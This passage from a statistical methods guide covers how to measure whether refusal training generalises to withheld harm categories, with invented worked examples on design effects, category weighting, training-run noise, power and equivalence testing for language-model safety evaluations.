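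Pooling prompts across categories can also exaggerate a difference between models. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, the two safer variants complied with 14.0% and 20.7% of the 300 HarmBench prompts, a difference of 20 replies. Cybercrime, the largest category, accounts for 15 of them. When each category is weighted equally, the rates are 11.2% and 15.8%, so the difference falls from 6.7 points to 4.6.

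### The design effect

The design effect, also called the Moulton factor, is 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per category and ρ is the correlation within a category. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

The invented categories average 90 prompts. If the correlation between prompts in the same category is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.05 = 5.45, so 450 prompts provide about as much information as 83 independent ones.

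Unequal categories make the loss larger for a prompt-weighted average. The correct *m* is then the average category size from the point of view of a randomly chosen prompt, which is the sum of the squared counts divided by the total:

*(200² + 100² + 50² + 50² + 50²) ÷ 450 = 128*

The design effect rises to 7.3, and the 450 prompts count as about 61.

The correlation of 0.05 is only an assumption. The spread of the invented gaps suggests a value closer to 0.012, which would give a design effect of about 2.5 and leave the equivalent of about 178 independent prompts. Even then, the researcher still needs to multiply the pooled standard error by the square root of the design effect and use the t multiplier for four degrees of freedom, which gives an interval from about −2 to 17.

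A related figure is the effective number of categories, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights, it is 5. With prompt weights, the invented data give:

*1 ÷ (0.444² + 0.222² + 3 × 0.111²) = 3.5*

If the true gaps vary between categories, a prompt-weighted average of these five is therefore only as stable as an equally weighted average of three or four. However many prompts the researcher adds in the same proportions, the full set can't give more precision than 3.5 ÷ ρ independent prompts, or about 70 when ρ is 0.05.

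HarmBench has an effective number of 5.9 categories out of seven, so its imbalance has little effect. The BeaverTails test rows have an effective number of about 6.2 categories out of 14. If results within a category had a correlation of 0.05, the 31,761 category labels in those rows would count as about 123 independent prompts.

The effective number accounts for unequal weights but not for overlap between categories. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.408 between their labels for hate speech and for discrimination, so the effective number probably overstates how much independent evidence those two categories provide.

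A drawback of equal weighting is that the noisy rates of small categories count as much as the precise rates of large ones. If prompts are equally noisy in every category, equal weights still give a more precise average than prompt weights in the invented design when ρ is above about 0.01. Below that, prompt weights are slightly more precise.

### When the training data are uneven

Reweighting the results can't correct an imbalance in the training data. Withholding the violence category from BeaverTails would remove nearly half of the unsafe rows, while withholding child abuse would remove about 1%. The comparison model described earlier, trained on a randomly reduced data set, controls for the effect of having less training data.

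Matching doesn't control for how much the comparison model learned about the category. If only 1% of the training prompts concern child abuse, including them may barely change how the model handles new prompts about it. The matched gap would then be small even if refusal doesn't carry over between categories. More training prompts in the same category might produce a larger gap.

The category results from Kumar and colleagues appear to show that scarce training data can make safety fine-tuning less effective. They withheld no categories from training, but some had few examples. The last column gives the share of harmful replies, pooled over three models, after standard DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model to favour the safe reply in each pair.

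| Category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% | 32.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% |
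| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 3.9% | 19.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Economic harm's share of the training data was less than a third of physical harm's, and the models gave harmful replies to economic-harm prompts almost four times as often as to physical-harm prompts. Across the seven categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the prompt-weighted rate of harmful replies was 29.7%, compared with 16.5% for the other five.

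Scarcity may well have contributed, but the table isn't enough to establish that. Weighting the categories equally gives rates of 28.3% and 19.7%, which reduces the difference between the two groups from 13.2 points to 8.6. A t-interval for the difference that treats the categories as the units runs from about −15 to 32 points, which includes zero.

The difference also depends on whether the "other, or not clearly harmful" category is included. Leaving it out raises the difference from 8.6 to 16.6 points. There is a good case for doing so, since a model has less reason to refuse those requests. But the same is true of some requests for professional advice or help with a political campaign, and those categories have two of the highest rates in the scarce group. Removing those two categories as well would lower the difference to about 11 points.

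The categories differed in other ways before training began. Kumar and colleagues report the starting models' harmful replies by benchmark, not by category, so economic harm may already have been the harder category. Pretraining, or earlier safety training that survived, may also explain why child sexual abuse drew no harmful replies despite having the least training data.

Economic harm wasn't especially scarce in absolute terms either. If the training split had the same proportions as the whole collection, each model was trained on roughly 250 pairs about it. Si and colleagues used only 200 safety prompts for all categories combined, and after conventional fine-tuning, four of their models complied with at most 7% of the harmful prompts on two tests. Those were different models and tests, so the comparison shows only that a few hundred examples can be enough in some settings.

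The training method mattered too, as the paper's gradual method cut harmful replies about economic harm from 32.6% to 8.2% without adding data on the subject. The rate of harmful replies fell by almost the same proportion in the scarce categories (75%) as in the others (73%). Kumar and colleagues emphasise that their method helped the scarce categories most, based on a fall of 22.2 percentage points compared with 12.1 for the others.

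To test whether a shortage of economic-harm prompts causes failures, a researcher would have to vary their number while keeping the total amount of training data, the other categories' proportions and the test fixed.

### Comparing the remedies

**Equal test counts** make every category's rate about equally precise, but how the researcher equalises them matters. The table compares three designs for the invented data, all with equal category weights. The last column adds the between-category variance of 35. Neither column includes the training-run noise that all the gaps share.

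| Test prompts | Total | Standard error, prompt noise only | Standard error, with category spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original counts | 450 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Every category cut to 50 | 250 | 2.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 90 in every category | 450 | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |

Throwing away prompts from large categories makes the estimate worse. Writing more prompts for the small ones helps only a little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only five categories.

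Weighting categories equally takes no extra work and suits a claim about harms in general. It prevents a large category from dominating the average, but a category with three prompts can still add a lot of noise. The researcher should set a minimum prompt count before seeing the results, then merge or expand any category below it.

**Fixing the training size** makes up for the data lost when a category is withheld. Using the same number of training prompts in every category also gives each category the same chance to affect the comparison model, but the smallest category then limits how many prompts the others can use. In BeaverTails, matching the child abuse category would mean using at most 1,664 rows per category and discarding about 98% of the violence rows.

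**Partial pooling** improves the estimates for individual categories by moving each gap towards the average, with the noisiest gaps moving furthest. The share of the distance that a gap keeps is:

*between-category variance ÷ (between-category variance + prompt-noise variance of the gap)*

Self-harm keeps 36% of its distance from the random-effects average of 6.4, as calculated earlier, so its estimated gap moves from 22 points to about 12. Cybercrime keeps 77% and moves only from 8 to 7.6. These estimates are less sensitive to lucky or unlucky prompts, but their average is also 6.4, so partial pooling also gives extra weight to categories near 100% refusal. A researcher can use partial pooling to judge which categories have the largest gaps and still report the equally weighted 8.0 as the average.

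## How many categories, prompts and training runs does a comparison need?

Researchers often use held-out category tests to choose between two training methods. Suppose method A produced the invented gaps used so far, and a researcher tests method B by holding out each of the same five categories in turn. The gaps for B are also invented.

| Category | Matched gap, method A | Matched gap, method B | Difference (A − B) |
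|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Fraud | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Harassment | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Weapons | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Average | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Withholding only self-harm would show B ahead by 12 points, withholding only fraud would show A ahead by 1 point, and withholding only weapons would show a tie.

### Comparing methods category by category

If the two sets of gaps came from unrelated categories, their variances would add. The standard error of the 3.2-point difference would then be the square root of (68 + 9.7) ÷ 5, or 3.9 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −6.9 to 13.3.

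But both methods were tested on the same categories, so the researcher can subtract one method's result from the other's within each category and analyse the five differences. Their standard deviation is 5.2 points, which gives a standard error of 2.3 and an interval of −3.2 to 9.6. Pairing narrows the interval a lot here because it removes whatever makes a category hard for both methods, but five categories are still too few to tell which method is better.

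The same method works on prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends comparing two models question by question, because models tend to find the same questions hard. In the invented data, the model trained without the self-harm category refused 34 self-harm prompts and the comparison model refused 45. If the 34 were all among the 45, the standard error of the 22-point gap would be 5.9 points instead of the 7.8 calculated earlier.

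Each method also needs its own comparison model, and pairing doesn't remove the errors these models add. If repeating a run typically changes refusal rates by 3 points, the two comparison models each add 9 to the variance of the average difference, which raises its standard error from 2.3 to about 4.8 points.

One way around this is to compare the two methods' refusal rates on the withheld categories directly, which needs no comparison models and takes ten training runs instead of twelve. This answers the slightly different question of which method refuses more harmful requests in unseen categories, which developers often want to know.

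### How much repeated training runs differ

The assumed 3 points need some support. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions, which tends to weaken refusal. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, harmfulness scores for the same recipe ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds. That 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, though some of the variation came from randomness in the models' answers.

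A newer study, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), found less variation, with the standard deviation of the attack success rate over three seeds ranging from 0.5 to 2.5 points. Three points lies between the older and newer estimates, so it is plausible for refusal, though perhaps a little high.

Very small tests can make this noise look very large. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports refusal rates of 20% and 40% for two runs of one configuration, but the test had ten prompts, so the runs differed by only two refusals.

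Randomness in how a model words each reply is a separate source of error. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from a single reply matched the verdict from repeated replies 92.5% of the time. Collecting several replies per prompt reduces this error without any new training. Lowering the sampling temperature also makes replies more consistent, because it makes the model's word choices more predictable. However, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering it for this purpose, because doing so changes the behaviour being measured.

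Repeating only the fine-tuning also misses random variation from pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to base models from 25 pretraining data sets, with three pretraining runs per data set and two post-training seeds per base model. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The intervals around these shares are wide, but repeating only the fine-tuning probably misses the larger source of random variation, the pretraining run.

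### Why more seeds can't replace more categories

Suppose a researcher trains the self-harm fold with five different seeds and gets gaps of 20, 23, 22, 25 and 20 points (also invented). The average is 22, with a t-interval from 19.4 to 24.6. This interval is a good estimate for self-harm with this base model and these prompts, but it is badly wrong for harms in general because it excludes the five-category average of 8. More seeds would only narrow the interval.

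A subtler mistake is to treat the gaps from different seeds in the same fold as separate observations, so that five seeds in each of five folds count as 25 observations. If the seeds within each fold agreed perfectly, the interval for method A would shrink from [−2.2, 18.2] to [4.9, 11.1], even though the extra runs added no information.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) avoids this in tests of coding agents by averaging the results of three seeds within each task, pairing the averages by task, and computing the standard error from the number of tasks. A refusal test should do the same, with categories in place of tasks.

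Knopov and Shvai (2026) point out in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that more test items can't remove the variation between training runs, and that neither more items nor more runs can show how the result depends on the choice of benchmark. Measuring that dependence requires several benchmarks or a model of how benchmarks arise. For a refusal test, this means using several harm categories.

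### Where extra effort helps most

The average gap for method A has a standard error of 3.7 points. About half of the underlying variance (33 of 68 squared points) is prompt noise, which more prompts can reduce. The table leaves out the error in the shared comparison model, and its estimates depend on any new categories resembling the old ones.

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval extends either side by |
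|---|---|---|
| Five categories, 450 prompts | 3.7 points | 10.2 points |
| Five categories, 900 prompts | 3.2 points | 8.9 points |
| Five categories, unlimited prompts | 2.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Ten categories, 450 prompts | 3.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Ten categories, 900 prompts | 2.6 points | 5.9 points |

Doubling the categories from five to ten reduces the standard error about as much as having unlimited prompts would. It also adds degrees of freedom, which lowers the t multiplier from 2.78 to 2.26. Even if the total stays at 450 prompts, ten categories give an interval as narrow as five categories with unlimited prompts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a similar calculation for agent benchmarks, estimating how reliably they would rank models with unlimited tasks.

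Adding categories or seeds requires more training runs, though. The next table includes the comparison model's error and is based on the assumption that every repeated run shifts refusal rates by 3 points, equally in all categories.

| Design | Training runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Five categories, one comparison model | 6 | 4.8 points |
| The same with twice the prompts | 6 | 4.4 points |
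| Five categories, five comparison models | 10 | 3.9 points |
| Ten categories, one comparison model | 11 | 4.0 points |
| Five categories, every model trained twice | 12 | 4.1 points |
| Ten categories, two comparison models | 12 | 3.4 points |

The first few extra runs should go to the comparison model, since its error affects every gap. After that, adding new categories is more useful than repeating the old folds. A researcher who can't find other distinct categories should repeat the comparison model and write more prompts.

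### How many categories can detect a gap

Power is the probability that a test finds an effect of a given size. A common approximation for the number of categories needed is:

*k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ δ²*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps, δ is the average gap to detect, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a formula of this form to work out how many seeds a comparison of game-playing agents needs. With an *s* of 8.25 and a δ of 8, the formula above gives 8.3, which rounds up to nine categories.

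That is slightly too few, because the formula treats *s* as known. The exact calculation uses the noncentral t-distribution, which describes the t-statistic when the true average isn't zero. It gives a power of about 78% with ten categories and 83% with eleven, so the comparison needs eleven. With five categories the power is only about 38%.

The number rises quickly for smaller gaps or thinner categories:

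| Average gap to detect | Categories needed, about 90 prompts each | Categories needed, 10 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 6 | 16 |
| 8 points | 11 | 32 |
| 5 points | 24 | 79 |

SORRY-Bench, with 44 categories of about ten prompts each, could detect an average gap of 8 points but probably not one of 5. Finding the 3.2-point difference between methods A and B would take about 23 categories in a paired comparison and about 60 in an unpaired one.

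All these numbers leave out the comparison model's error. If that error is 3 points, a test with one comparison model has at most a 76% chance of detecting an 8-point gap, however many categories it uses. With five comparison models, about 13 categories would be enough.

The standard deviation of 8.25 points is a rough estimate because it comes from five gaps. Its 95% interval runs from 4.9 to 23.7 points, and across that range, detecting an 8-point gap requires between 6 and about 70 categories.

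Knopov and Shvai tested how well such a small pilot works for choosing a sample size. They took pilots of five runs per method from a collection of 1,000 image classifiers, used each pilot's variance to choose a sample size, and drew fresh runs. They aimed for an 80% chance of success but got 60% to 66%, mostly because about two thirds of the pilots led to samples that were too small. Planning with an upper 80% confidence bound on the variance raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%. For method A, using that bound would require about 23 categories instead of 11.

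### A non-significant gap does not show generalisation

The 95% interval for method A includes zero, with a p-value of about 0.10, but this does not show that withholding a category does no harm. The test has 38% power to detect a true average gap of 8 points, so it would miss such a gap more often than it would find it. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a non-significant result may mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one.

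Method B's gaps average 4.8 points and vary less than method A's, so its interval runs from 0.9 to 8.7 and excludes zero. Someone who took "not significant" to mean "generalises" would conclude that A generalises and B doesn't, even though A has the larger average gap and by far the worst single category.

### Testing for a negligible gap

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses the size of that difference, called the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends basing it on the smallest effect of interest. In back pain research, for instance, that can be 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because patients who improve by that much say they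 feel slightly better.

For refusal, a margin of 5 percentage points means accepting up to one additional harmful answer per 20 harmful requests. A developer might accept that for spam but not for weapons, where it could turn a 2% failure rate into 7%. The researcher should therefore base the margin on the consequences of harmful answers and set it before seeing any gaps.

The usual method consists of two one-sided t-tests. For method A with a 5-point margin, they work as follows:

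1. Test whether the average gap is above −5. The t-statistic is (8 + 5) ÷ 3.69 = 3.5, and the p-value is 0.01, so the data rule out a gap of −5 or lower.
2. Test whether the average gap is below 5. The t-statistic is (8 − 5) ÷ 3.69 = 0.8. It would have to be below −2.13 to rule out a gap of 5 or more, and the p-value is 0.77.
3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. Here the second fails, so the claim fails.

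An equivalent check is whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests has its own 5% error rate. It runs from 0.1 to 15.9 points for method A and from 1.8 to 7.8 for method B, so both fail. A developer who wouldn't mind if withholding raised refusal can skip the first test, but both methods would still fail the second.

The tests are hard to pass with so few categories. If the true average gap were zero and the standard deviation stayed at 8.25 points, a researcher would need about 25 categories for an 80% chance of passing both tests at 5 points. With 15 categories, the standard deviation would have to be about 6 points or less for the same chance. The second test alone would need about 19 categories at a standard deviation of 8.25, or nearly 50 if the true average gap were 2 points.

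Knopov and Shvai began their work after a failure of this kind. Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33. A simulation based on those four runs suggested that two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of passing the test even if the methods were identical, and that 12 runs per method were needed for an 80% chance.

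Equivalence is easier to show when the noise is small and the claim is narrow. *DACE* (2026) compares two safety training methods over three seeds each. On XSTest, the proportion of harmless requests that the models answered differed by 0.03 points, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.23. The 90% interval for the difference lies within 1 point of zero, so the two methods are equivalent on those prompts to within that margin.

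An equivalence test can also pass when it shouldn't if the worst cases are rare. Knopov and Shvai warn that when a small fraction of training runs fails completely, a sample of five runs will often include no failures, so the test will pass too often. The same risk applies to harm categories if withholding them from training does little damage to most and severe damage to a few.

### What to report

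For method A, a reader would need roughly the following, with all the numbers invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Refusals when trained on and when withheld | Cybercrime 184 and 168 of 200; fraud 95 and 93 of 100; harassment 40 and 37 of 50; weapons 49 and 48 of 50; self-harm 45 and 34 of 50 |
| Choice of categories | All five, fixed before training |
| Training runs | One per fold and one comparison model |
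| Target of inference | Average gap over similar harms, including unlisted ones |
| Interval | 8.0 points, −2.2 to 18.2 (95% t-interval, four degrees of freedom, comparison-model error left out) |
| Equivalence | Not shown at a margin of 5 points (90% interval 0.1 to 15.9) |
| Most influential category removed | 4.5 points without self-harm, −0.3 to 9.3 |

The counts let readers recalculate everything else. It helps to add how many prompts each model refused that the other did not, because the totals don't show whether the two models failed on the same prompts. A report should also name the judge, because *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* found that conclusions about fine-tuning could change with the benchmark and the judge.

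A written plan lets readers check whether choices were made in advance. *Memory or a Clock?* had a plan file that fixed the architectures, the task, the training budget and the rule for choosing seeds before any run started. A plan for a refusal test would also fix the category boundaries, the margin and the interval method.

Both methods in a comparison should get the same number of training runs. *HARC* (2026) retrains its own method with three seeds but gives each competing method one, so readers can't tell whether a competitor's score was unusually high or low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A comparison of fine-tuning methods could do something similar by training a model with method A twice and comparing the two results. If they differ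 by 3 points, a 3-point advantage for method B is weak evidence that B is better.

The influence check in the last row is the largest change from the cluster jackknife. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* leaves out whole benchmarks in the same way, to see whether a few of them drive its results. Removing self-harm shows how much method A's average gap depends on one category. It doesn't give a better estimate of that gap, because the loss of refusal on self-harm may be real and may be the most important finding. The comparison between the methods depends on self-harm even more than A's average does, as B's advantage falls from 3.2 points to 1.0 without it.
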